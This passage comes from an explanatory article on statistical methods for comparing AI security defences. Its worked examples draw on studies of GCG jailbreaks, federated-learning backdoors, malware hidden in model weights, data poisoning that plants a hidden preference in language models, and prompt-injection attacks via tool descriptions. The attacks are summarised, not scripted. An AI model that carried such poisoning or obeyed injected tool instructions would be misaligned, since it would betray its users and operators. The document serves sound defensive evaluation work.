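| 293 | 80% | 11 points |
| 500 | 96% | 10 points |

These figures use the normal approximation and assume that each defence is tested on its own set of prompts. If both defences are tested on the same prompts and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, about 150 prompts are enough for 80% power. Repeated samples of the same prompt add less information than new prompts. With five samples per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, each defence would need about 880 trials on 176 prompts to match 293 independent trials.

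Many of the subsets are small because attacks take a lot of compute. GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for every prompt at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues accept that academic researchers don't always have the compute for a full dataset, but note that inconsistent subsets force others to rerun every earlier defence on their own selection. They recommend fixed, published subsets where the full set would take too much compute.

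More prompts don't remove every source of uncertainty. In one experiment, GCG's success rate against the same Llama model ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the prompt template and the model's numerical precision. If a comparison takes one defence's ASR from an earlier paper, such differences in setup could produce a gap of this size even with thousands of prompts.

### Why significant results from small experiments exaggerate

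The last column of the table shows a second drawback of low power. With 100 trials per defence and true rates of 30% and 20%, the observed gap has to reach about 12 points to be significant. A result that exactly matched the true gap of 10 points would not be significant, so every significant result overstates the difference. The significant results show an average gap of 16 points.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this factor, here 1.6, the exaggeration ratio. The paper also calculates how often a significant result has the wrong sign, which in a defence evaluation would mean that the worse defence appeared better. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and a wrong sign is practically impossible. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

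One of their examples is a psychology study that found a 17-percentage-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Based on research on elections, they judged 2 points to be at the upper end of plausible true differences. If the true difference were 2 points, a study with the same standard error would have 6% power. Its significant results would overstate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

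The assumed effect has to come from outside the experiment. The gap observed in a significant result is probably exaggerated, so power calculated from it will probably be too high. Published gaps between similar defences are a possible source, but they are exaggerated too, because journals prefer significant results. Gelman and Carlin therefore suggest trying a range of plausible effects. For example, if the true rates in the comparison with 100 trials were 30% and 25%, its power would be about 12%, and significant results would overstate the gap by a factor of three.

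With only a few runs, a t-test is more likely to be significant when the runs happen to lie close together. Significant results from small experiments therefore tend to understate the variation between runs as well as exaggerate the gap between defences. Both errors would lead someone planning a replication from the published mean and standard deviation to choose too few runs.

### An algorithm compared with itself

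Reinforcement learning researchers met these problems years before most work on language model defences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test averaged over the whole of training gave p = 0.0016 for the difference between the two groups, although both came from the same algorithm.

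In a similar demonstration in 2018, Colas and colleagues compared two identical copies of DDPG, labelled "Algo1" and "Algo2", using learning curves averaged over five seeds each. Welch's test still gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

A single false positive proves little, since a valid test produces one in every 20 such comparisons. Repeating the comparison many times gives more useful evidence, and any researcher can do it. Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time. Welch's test found one somewhat more than 5% of the time, perhaps because the scores formed two clusters instead of one bell curve.

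The bootstrap does badly here because its intervals are too narrow. It treats the five runs as the whole population, so its variance estimate is a fifth too small on average, and it doesn't widen the interval as the t-distribution does. For five normally distributed runs per group, its interval extends about 1.75 ordinary standard errors on each side, while the t-test requires 2.31. That difference alone would produce a false-positive rate of about 12%.

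The 2019 study compared more tests on normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions. The skewed distribution was lognormal, with a long tail of high values.

| Test | When its false-positive rate rose above 5% |
|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Up to about 10% with skewed data, even in large samples; slightly with two-peaked data and fewer than 10 runs |
| Student's t-test | As for Welch's test, with slightly higher rates |
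| Bootstrap | With fewer than about 40 runs, even for two identical normal distributions |
| Permutation test | With fewer than 5 runs |
| Mann-Whitney test | Above 10% for two-peaked data with unequal spreads; very high when only one distribution was skewed |
| t-test on ranks | As for Mann-Whitney, and also with fewer than 5 runs |

The Mann-Whitney test became worse with more runs when only one distribution was skewed. Colas and colleagues had given the two distributions the same median, but a rank test also responds to differences in shape, and more runs make those differences easier to detect.

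They recommend Welch's test, with a significance level below 0.05, such as 0.01, if the data may not be normal. They advise against the bootstrap below 50 runs and the permutation test below 10. The advice on permutation tests seems too general. An exact permutation test can't exceed its stated false-positive rate when both samples come from the same distribution, so the excess false positives with very few runs must come from their implementation.

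With three runs per group and a true gap of two standard deviations, the bootstrap detected the difference 80% of the time and Welch's test 37%. The bootstrap's higher rate is not a reason to prefer it, because it rejects the null hypothesis too easily whether or not there is a difference.

### The smallest p-value a rank test can give

With three runs per group, the Mann-Whitney test never gave a significant result, however large the gap between the defences. There are 20 ways to divide six ranked values into two groups of three. If the defences are equally good, all 20 are equally likely, and in two of them every value in one group is below every value in the other. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

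The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the same smallest possible p-value as the sign test for a given number of pairs. It ranks the differences within pairs by size, ignoring sign, and checks whether the positive or the negative ones have higher ranks.

| Runs per defence, or pairs | Smallest p-value, Mann-Whitney | Smallest p-value, Wilcoxon signed-rank |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
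| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

These limits don't depend on the size of the gap. If three runs gave ASRs of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 for one defence and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for another, the Mann-Whitney p-value would still be 0.10, while Welch's test would give about one in a million. Welch's figure assumes that the run rates are normally distributed, which can't be checked with three values. Even so, with a gap this large, the 0.10 is not a good reason to think the defences might be equal. A researcher who plans to use a rank test at the 0.05 level needs at least four runs per defence, or six pairs if the runs are paired.

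Applying a t-test to the ranks does not solve the problem. When one defence's three runs all score below the other's, the test gives p = 0.02, but two identical defences would produce this result 10% of the time. Ruxton's suggestion of using Welch's test on ranks has the same weakness with three runs per defence.

### Three p-values from six seeds

*When Does Trust Help?* gives a real example with six seeds. In the systems it studies, ten clients jointly train a model to detect network intrusions, and some of them try to plant a backdoor. The defences decide which clients the server should trust. RepGuard compares the clients' models with a trusted model trained on clean data, while FLTrust, an older defence, compares their updates with a trusted update.

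When the clients had very different data, the average ASR was 0.48 for RepGuard (standard deviation 0.31) and 0.86 for FLTrust (standard deviation 0.15). The reported p-values are 0.008 from a paired t-test and 0.06 from the Wilcoxon test. Welch's test on the printed averages and standard deviations gives t = 2.70 with 7.2 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.03.

The paired t-test gives a smaller p-value than Welch's because the two defences' rates tended to rise and fall together across seeds. Its p-value implies a correlation of about 0.76. The seed may also have determined how the data were divided among the clients, making the attack easier or harder against both defences. The 95% interval for the gap is about 0.15 to 0.61 with pairing and 0.05 to 0.71 without.

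The Wilcoxon result is less discouraging than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.06 is nearly the lowest the test can give with six pairs. The smallest possible value is 0.031 and the next is 0.0625. The reported value fits a result in which five seeds favoured RepGuard and one either tied or favoured FLTrust by a smaller margin than any of the others. The paired t-test also uses the size of the differences, but it needs them to be roughly normal, which they may not be because FLTrust's average of 0.86 is close to the maximum of 1. RepGuard probably did better in this setting, but six seeds leave the size of the difference very uncertain.

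If the six-seed average of 0.48 includes the three pilot runs, which averaged 0.36, the three new runs averaged 0.60. On another dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the gap between FLTrust and a variant called RepGuard+ lost its significance. With six seeds, their rates were 0.586 and 0.400 (p = 0.20).

A difference of 19 points remained, much smaller than in the pilot, and the paper does not claim it is real. The smaller difference fits the pattern Gelman and Carlin describe. With three pairs, a paired t-test is significant only if the average difference is at least 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences, so a significant pilot result probably overstates the gap, understates the variation, or both. RepGuard+ had a standard deviation of 0.27 over the six seeds. If FLTrust varied as much, an unpaired comparison would need about 34 seeds per defence to detect a true gap of 19 points with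 80% power. Adding seeds after seeing the first results can also affect the p-value, depending on when the researcher decides to stop.

### When one defence has many more runs

Suppose defence A has 20 runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and defence B has 3 runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. A contributes 0.05²/20 = 0.000125 to the squared standard error in Welch's test, and B contributes 0.15²/3 = 0.0075, which is 98% of the total. The standard error is 0.087, with about 2.1 degrees of freedom. To be significant, t has to exceed about 4.2, which requires a gap of more than about 36 percentage points between the two means.

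For an observed gap of 12 points, Student's test gives p = 0.008, while Welch's gives about 0.30. Student's pooled standard deviation is only 0.066 because most of the runs come from the less variable defence, so its standard error is 0.041, about half of Welch's. With 21 degrees of freedom, a gap of 9 points would be significant under Student's test.

The next table shows what happens to Welch's test if the researcher divides the runs differently but both standard deviations stay the same.

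| Runs of A (SD 0.05) | Runs of B (SD 0.15) | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.091 | 2.4 | gap ± 0.33 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.087 | 2.1 | gap ± 0.36 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.047 | 12.0 | gap ± 0.10 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.044 | 9.3 | gap ± 0.10 |
| 6 | 17 | 0.042 | 21.0 | gap ± 0.09 |

Seventeen extra runs of A make the interval slightly wider. They reduce the standard error by about 4%, but they also reduce the degrees of freedom, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from B's variance, which is estimated from only three runs. The same 17 runs would have been far more useful for B. The most efficient division is in proportion to the standard deviations, here one run of A for every three of B. Researchers rarely know the standard deviations in advance, but an equal division does almost as well.

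Skewed data make unequal numbers of runs harder to handle. *Performance of five two-sample location tests for skewed distributions with unequal variances* (Fagerland and Sandvik, 2009) compared tests in simulations with many combinations of skewness, variance, sample size and size ratio. The tests were Student's, Welch's, a version of Welch's that discards extreme values, the Mann-Whitney test, and the Brunner-Munzel test, a rank test that allows for unequal spreads. Small changes in the distributions could alter a test's performance markedly. The paper recommended Welch's test more often than any other, but concluded that no simple rule covers every case. Run rates near zero are skewed, so no standard test is safe for comparing 20 runs of one strong defence with 3 of another.

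### Why the numbers become unequal, and when that biases the average

Unequal numbers of runs don't bias the averages if the reason for the imbalance has nothing to do with the results. For example, a defence that calls a second model may cost three times as much to test, so a researcher with a fixed budget may give it a third as many runs. If the researcher sets these numbers in advance, the smaller sample makes that defence's average less precise but doesn't bias it.

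Crashes and time limits are more dangerous, because which runs they remove may depend on whether the attack is working. Suppose 30 of 100 attack conversations would succeed if they all ran to the end. If the successful ones take longer and a time limit cuts off ten of them, dropping the unfinished conversations gives an ASR of 20/90, or 22%. If the limit instead cuts off 20 conversations that would have failed, the ASR becomes 30/80, or 38%. The same time limit can bias the results for two defences differently, since one of them may slow down the attack.

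A simple check is to count every missing trial first as a successful attack, then as a failed one. If attacks on a defence succeed in 18 of 90 completed trials and another 10 trials crash, the ASR over all 100 trials must lie between 18% and 28%. If the conclusion is the same at both ends of that range, the missing trials can't have caused it.

If some training runs produce a defence that plainly doesn't work and the researcher discards them, the average of the remaining runs describes the defences that a developer would release, provided the developer would notice and discard the same failures. It doesn't describe the training method as a whole. The researcher should apply the same rule for discarding runs to both defences, without looking at their ASRs.

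Some attacks stop at their first success, which creates an imbalance automatically. A weak defence then faces fewer attack trials than a strong one. Suppose that every attempt has a 20% chance of success, and that the attack makes at most five attempts per prompt. We can summarise the results in three ways:

- Dividing all successes by all attempts gives an ASR of about 20%.
- Calculating a success rate for each prompt and averaging these rates gives about 36%, because a prompt that succeeds at once counts as 100%.
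- Counting the prompts on which any attempt succeeded gives about 67%.

Only the 20% describes a single attempt, and it is correct only if all prompts are equally difficult. If half of the prompts always succeeded and the other half never did, a single attempt would succeed 50% of the time. But each easy prompt contributes one attempt and each hard prompt five, so dividing successes by attempts gives one in six, or 17%.

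The 67% is the case-level ASR for an attacker with five attempts. Beyer and colleagues list varying attack budgets and confusing single-trial with many-trial ASRs among the common faults of safety evaluations. A researcher can estimate the single-attempt ASR from an attack that stops early by using only the first attempt on each prompt. This gives every prompt equal weight and every defence the same number of trials.

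## What does a reported p-value leave out, and how can a reader check it?

A large difference between defences can give the same p-value as a small one measured over more trials. If attacks succeed in 300 of 1,000 independent trials against one defence and 250 of 1,000 against another, the difference is 5 percentage points and the p-value is about 0.012. With 26,000 trials per defence, success rates of 30% and 29% also give a p-value of about 0.012. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 8.9 percentage points in the first experiment and from 0.2 to 1.8 in the second. A developer might switch defences for the first result but not for the second.

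### The 2016 statement on p-values

The American Statistical Association (ASA) published guidance on p-values in 2016. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, opens with the mathematician George Cobb's question of why so many colleges teach p = 0.05. He answered that colleges teach it because scientists and journal editors use it, and that those people use it because they learned it in college.

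The statement has six principles, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists in full. A p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a particular statistical model. It does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the data. It also doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect, and by itself it is not a good measure of evidence. The other two principles are that researchers should report their analyses fully and that nobody should base a conclusion or a policy only on whether p passes a threshold.

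The probability that a defence is better also depends on how plausible the improvement was before the experiment, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this probability is 99%. Suppose researchers compare 1,000 new defences with an old one, and 100 are really better while the other 900 are equally good. If each experiment has 80% power, the tests will on average detect 80 of the real improvements and produce 45 false positives at the 0.05 level. About 36% of the significant results (45 of 125) are then false positives, even though every test was done correctly.

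*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a longer guide to such misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that people make fewer errors when they see an estimate with its confidence interval. They are less likely to declare that an effect exists or doesn't exist, and more likely to discuss how large it might be. Many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

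### Should 0.05 remain the threshold?

Wasserstein, then the ASA's executive director, hoped the statement would lead to a "post p<0.05 era", according to *ASA Releases Statement on P-values and Statistical Significance*. Statisticians still disagree about what should come next.

The editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* called null hypothesis significance testing invalid and banned it from the journal in 2015, according to Nuzzo (2020) in *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance & P-Values*. In 2019, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane made a more moderate proposal in *Nature*, supported by more than 800 signatories. They would keep p-values but stop sorting results into "significant" and "non-significant", because a threshold makes nearly identical results look contradictory and encourages researchers to treat a non-significant difference as no difference.

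Others want a stricter threshold. Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed in 2018 that claims of new discoveries should require p < 0.005, and that results between 0.005 and 0.05 should count only as suggestive. The next table shows the results of applying both thresholds to the 1,000 comparisons above, with the same number of trials in each experiment.

| Threshold | Real improvements detected, of 100 | False positives, of 900 | Share of significant results that are false |
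|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.005 | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |

The stricter threshold removes nine tenths of the false positives but misses half of the real improvements. Restoring the power to 80% would take about 70% more trials, which is a lot of computation if every trial involves training a model.

Lakens and colleagues replied in the same year that no single threshold suits every study. They asked researchers to choose a threshold before the experiment and justify it by the harm each kind of error would do. A task force appointed by the ASA's president also defended significance tests in 2021, as long as researchers apply and interpret them properly. People who favour keeping a threshold point out that many decisions, such as whether to release a defence, have only two outcomes, and that a rule fixed in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

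All these groups want better designs and fuller reports, and reporting the gap, its confidence interval and the exact p-value can satisfy most of them. Readers who prefer a threshold of 0.005 to 0.05 can then apply it, which they can't do if a paper reports only "p < 0.05".

### How many comparisons were there?

The p-value also depends on the assumption that researchers did not pick the comparison because its result looked good. Seven defences form 21 pairs, and if no defence differs from any other, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 44% with large samples and equal spreads. A paper that highlights its one significant pair could therefore easily be reporting noise. The simpler formula 1 − 0.95²¹ gives 66%, which is too high because it treats the 21 tests as independent, although each defence appears in six of them.

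The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it reduces power a lot. Holm's method, published in 1979, gives the same guarantee and always finds at least as many differences. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and declares only the earlier ones significant.

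The Benjamini-Hochberg method, from 1995, allows some false positives but limits the false discovery rate, which is their expected share among the results declared significant. To apply it, a reader finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.05 × k/m, then declares the k results with the smallest p-values significant. The method's guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, while Holm's holds for any dependence.

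The next table applies the three methods to a new defence that researchers compare with six older ones. The p-values are invented.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.041 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
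| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **3** | **5** |

Holm's method suits a paper that makes a separate claim about each older defence, when the researchers want to avoid even one false claim. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening of many candidates, when researchers will test the promising ones again. A claim that the new defence beats all six older ones needs no correction, because all six p-values have to be below 0.05. If the claim is false for even one older defence, that comparison has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the whole claim does too. The table does not support this claim, because one p-value is 0.300.

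A correction can cover only the comparisons that the researchers disclose. If they tried four attacks, three judges and two versions of the ASR, but reported only the best combination, readers cannot include the other 23 in a Holm correction.

### Looking early and choosing late

Researchers can also make several comparisons without adding a defence or an attack, by testing the same two defences again as runs accumulate. Suppose they run five seeds, find p = 0.09, add five more, and plan to stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. Each look at the data is another opportunity for a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the consequences in 1969 for normally distributed data with a known variance and equally spaced looks:

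| Number of looks, each at the 0.05 level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Five independent experiments would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Testing the data five times as a single experiment grows gives only a 14% chance, because each test includes all the earlier data. But the chance keeps rising with more tests, and researchers who kept adding trials and retesting indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference between two identical defences.

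Looking at the results early is legitimate if researchers lower the p-value threshold to account for it. Under a method Stuart Pocock published in 1977, researchers who plan five equally spaced looks at the data use a threshold of about 0.016 at each one, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

The choice of test can have a similar effect. Four successes in ten attacks against none in ten gave p-values from 0.025 to 0.087, depending on the test, so trying every test and reporting the smallest p-value gives a higher false-positive rate than using any one of them. Switching to a one-sided test after seeing which defence did better halves the p-value and doubles the false-positive rate to 10%. A reader should expect a paper to give a reason for using a one-sided test, and for any change of test between similar tables.

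### Recomputing a p-value

Readers can check many published tests with a calculator. Welch's test needs only the mean, standard deviation and number of independent observations for each defence.

*GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers that a reader can use to practise checking p-values. It studies malware hidden in a model's weights. Each weight is a 32-bit number, and an attacker can replace its least significant bits with pieces of a malicious file while barely changing how the model behaves. The GrayShield defence overwrites those bits with a pattern that does not depend on the hidden file. The main measure is recovery reduction, the fall in the percentage of hidden bits that the attacker reads back correctly. Recovery starts at practically 100%, and guessing would give 50%, so erasing the file completely should give a reduction of about 50 percentage points.

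Across eight combinations of model and malicious file, recovery reduction was 49.72 ± 0.54 for GrayShield and 50.00 ± 2.64 for PatternMask, which writes one fixed pattern everywhere. Squaring each standard deviation and dividing by eight gives 0.036 and 0.871. These add up to 0.908, and the square root, 0.953, is the standard error of the difference. Dividing the gap of 0.28 by 0.953 gives t = 0.29, with 7.6 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.78.

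Some papers print an effect size instead of the means and standard deviations. The usual one is Cohen's d, the gap between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. With n observations per defence,

t = d × √(n/2)

For paired observations, t = d × √n with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of pairs and d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

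Foundjem and colleagues report two Welch tests with n = 8. The tests compare the change in model accuracy under GrayShield with the change under PatternMask and under post-training quantization (PTQ), which rounds the weights to 8-bit precision.

| Comparison | Printed d | Printed p | p from d, 8 per defence | p from d, 8 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrayShield and PatternMask | 0.42 | 0.009 | about 0.4 | 0.27 |
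| GrayShield and PTQ | 0.78 | below 0.001 | about 0.14 | 0.06 |

The printed figures are inconsistent with one another, perhaps because the number of observations or the design was different. The printed p-values already include a Bonferroni correction for two tests, which can only have raised them. In the same table, the figures for a one-sample test are consistent, since d = 0.86 with eight observations gives almost exactly the printed p-value of 0.046.

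Whatever the correct p-values are, the differences in accuracy are tiny. In the comparison of the defences, accuracy rose by an average of 0.10 percentage points under GrayShield and fell by 0.09 under PatternMask. Each accuracy figure comes from 512 test examples, so one example changes it by about 0.2 points, more than either average change.

The eight observations are combinations of four models and two malicious files, not repeated trials. All used one run seed, so they show how results vary across those combinations but not how they would vary with a new seed. Foundjem and colleagues specified more than a dozen hypotheses in advance, which protects against choosing tests after seeing the results, but they applied the Bonferroni correction to only two. They also tested whether each of seven defences differed from the 50-point target. Four of these tests gave significant p-values, but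 the largest, 0.046, would not remain significant after Holm's correction across all seven.

### A non-significant result does not show equality

The hidden file might survive if the attacker encodes it more cleverly, for example by storing every bit three or five times, so Foundjem and colleagues tried five encodings. GrayShield's average recovery reductions were 49.5, 50.0, 50.4, 50.2 and 49.6 points. A one-sample t-test on these five averages did not reject a true mean of 50. The supplement calls this the most critical test in the paper and treats the result as confirmation that only chance-level recovery remains. The supplement reports a p-value of 0.745, while the main text reports 0.822 for what appears to be the same comparison. Recalculating the p-value from the rounded averages gives 0.745.

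Neither p-value can confirm that the mean is 50. A test fails to reject the null hypothesis when the data are compatible with it, and noisy data are compatible with a wide range of means. Gaussian noise, one of the weaker defences in the paper, had a standard deviation of 15 points over eight combinations. With that much variation, the test would also fail to reject a mean of 50 for a defence that averaged 38 points, even though the attacker could read about 62% of the bits correctly. Treating non-rejection as proof therefore favours small, noisy experiments.

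The confidence interval is much better evidence than the p-value. For the five averages it runs from about 49.5 to 50.4 points, which rules out a mean far from 50 for encodings like these. The same calculation over the eight combinations gives 49.3 to 50.2 for GrayShield and 47.8 to 52.2 for PatternMask. Both intervals include 50, but GrayShield's is much narrower, which the two non-significant results alone would not show.

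The paper also has an argument that doesn't depend on statistics. If a defence replaces every bit that could hold the file, and the new bits don't depend on the file, then the file can't be recovered from those bits, however it was encoded. The experiment mainly checks that the program does what this argument assumes.

### Testing for equivalence

Researchers who want to show that two defences are about equally good can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would regard as unimportant. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that A's mean exceeds B's by at least the margin, and one of the hypothesis that B's mean exceeds A's by at least the margin. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 0.05 level, the data support a gap smaller than the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference in means lies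 entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

The table shows four invented results with ten runs per defence, equal spreads and a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Observed gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 7.8 to 16.2 | 8.5 to 15.5 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 1.3 to 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
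| 2 | 1.5 | −1.2 to 5.2 | −0.6 to 4.6 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 4.0 | −6.4 to 10.4 | −4.9 to 8.9 | No | No |

The last two rows have the same gap, and neither result is statistically significant, but only the more precise experiment shows that the defences are similar. The second row shows that a gap can be real and still too small to matter.

GrayShield would pass such a test. The paper defines near-chance recovery as 49% to 51% of bits correct, a margin of one percentage point either side of 50%, and the 90% interval for the five averages, 49.6% to 50.3%, falls within that range.

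Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, used equivalence tests to check whether two protections interfere with each other in the same model. Watermarking teaches a model unusual answers to a secret set of images so that its owner can later prove ownership. Szyller and Asokan combined watermarking and similar methods with adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool with altered images, and with differentially private training, which limits how much the model learns about any one person. They trained each single-protection model five times and each combination ten times.

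Szyller and Asokan first used Welch's test to look for a difference. If the difference was significant, they ran two one-sided tests, also in Welch's form, to check whether it was within the margin. The margin for model accuracy was 10 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, adding differential privacy made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, but one within 10 points, so they did not count it as a conflict. Without the second step, they might have reported a small loss of accuracy as a failure.

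The procedure skips the equivalence test when Welch's test finds no significant difference, which is when a reader most needs it. This probably mattered little for the accuracy results, since their standard deviations were mostly a few points or less. In a noisier experiment, a reader could mistake a lack of data for evidence that the defences don't conflict.

Szyller and Asokan also changed a margin after seeing the results. When they added adversarial training, equivalence tests for accuracy with a 10-point margin gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.07 on two datasets. They widened the margin to 11 points, which lowered the p-values to 0.005 and 0.002, and concluded that there was no conflict over accuracy. They disclose the change, but a test no longer limits the false-positive rate to 5% when its margin is chosen to fit the data. The results support only the weaker conclusion that the loss in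 accuracy was probably below 11 points but may have been as large as 10.

### When a defence helps but does not stop the attack

Some claims don't depend on equality or a close comparison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to write very short answers to ordinary questions. They deleted every answer that detectably referred to the target and trained other models on the rest. The trained models still tended to name the target when asked for their favourite country or leader. The ASR is the share of such questions on which they named it.

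Draganov and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning the training data, including a control that deleted 10% of the data at random, on four models and four targets in 96 training runs. They report a mean and a variance for each method but no p-values, because repeating every condition five times would have been too expensive. They claim only that no tested defence reduces the attack's effect to the level seen with clean data.

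The numbers are sufficient for that claim. Models trained on clean data had an average ASR of 0.25%. The best of the six methods, which had another model paraphrase every answer, left an average ASR of 35.9%. Its variance of 0.029 over 16 runs gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 45%. No reasonable test or correction would bring that interval near 0.25%. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, tested on fewer runs, reduced ASR to 0% for one target but left it between 34% and 56% for the other three.

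Paraphrasing did lower the ASR in these trials. The random control left an average ASR of 55.7%, about 20 points more than paraphrasing. In the published results, paired by model and target, paraphrasing had the lower ASR in 15 of the 16 pairs. A paired t-test gives a 95% interval of 11 to 28 points for the reduction and a p-value below 0.001, even after multiplying by five because paraphrasing was picked as the best of five real methods. The 16 pairs share four models and four targets, so this precision applies only to those combinations.

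### Overlapping confidence intervals

Readers often compare two defences by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, use this rule to evaluate a defence against prompt injection. The defence puts markers around the user's text so that the model can tell that text apart from its instructions. The older version picks the markers from a fixed pool, and the new one generates fresh markers for every request.

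Against an attack that used disguised spelling and an urgent tone, the new version reduced the ASR on a Llama model from 88% to 38%, with 100 trials per version. The 95% Wilson intervals are far apart, which is strong evidence of a difference. On a DeepSeek model, the ASR fell from 45% to 38%. The intervals overlap (35.6% to 54.8% and 29.1% to 47.8%), and Dorzhiev and Liu conclude that the reduction was not statistically significant.

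That conclusion is correct, since a chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.31, but the overlap doesn't establish it. Two ordinary 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the estimates exceeds 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. A test at the 0.05 level requires the gap to exceed only 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. If the standard errors are equal, the overlap rule requires a gap about 41% larger than the test does, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

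If the new version's ASR on DeepSeek had been 30%, its Wilson interval (21.9% to 39.6%) would still have overlapped the older version's. But a chi-square test on 45 and 30 successes out of 100 each gives a p-value of about 0.03, and Fisher's exact test also gives one below 0.05.

The interval for the gap is more useful than either separate interval. On DeepSeek, Newcombe's method gives a range from 7 points worse to 20 points better, so the new markers may help considerably on that model or not at all.

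Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that the benefit depends on how vulnerable the model was to begin with. A significant result on one model and a non-significant result on another would not show that the benefits differ, because the two estimates might be almost the same. Comparing the benefits directly does show a difference here. The ASR fell by 50 points on Llama and 7 on DeepSeek, and the 43-point difference has a 95% interval of about 25 to 61, if the trials are independent. However, two models are too few to show whether vulnerability is the reason.

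Fourteen of the paper's 16 attack prompts had only 30 trials per version. The paper gives the half-width of the Wilson interval at a rate of 50% as 0.09, but its own formula gives about 0.17 for 30 trials. For a combined attack, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 20%, but Newcombe's interval for the change runs from a 3-point increase to a 41-point reduction. Dorzhiev and Liu rightly call that result directional and ask for more trials.

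## Can a statistically sound difference still be wrong about the defence?

A significance test can't account for anything that stayed the same in every run, such as the attack, the judge or the program that runs the experiment. If one of these favours a defence, more runs will make the misleading difference more significant without removing the advantage.

### When the test program affects the outcome

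Bounite and Iklassov study "content-free state", meaning details of a run that are unrelated to the agent, the attack or the defence. Their main experiments use Agent Security Bench (ASB), a test for AI agents that use software tools. In each of its 400 cases, the agent has two harmless tools and one attacker tool, whose description contains an injected instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker tool.

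The tests covered seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, run on a server that always gave the same output for the same input. Repeating a run with identical settings reproduced all 400 verdicts. Changing only the hash seed, a number that Python uses when it arranges the items in a set, altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts. Across seeds, no agent's ASR moved by more than 5 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out. For Gemma-3-27B, 7% of the verdicts differed between two seeds that both gave an ASR of 8.2%.

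ASB puts the tool names in a Python set, so the seed determines whether the agent sees the attacker tool first or last. Bounite and Iklassov made 20,770 comparisons, each of one case under two seeds. The verdict changed in 1,313 of them, but in none of the 5,439 where both seeds gave the same tool order.

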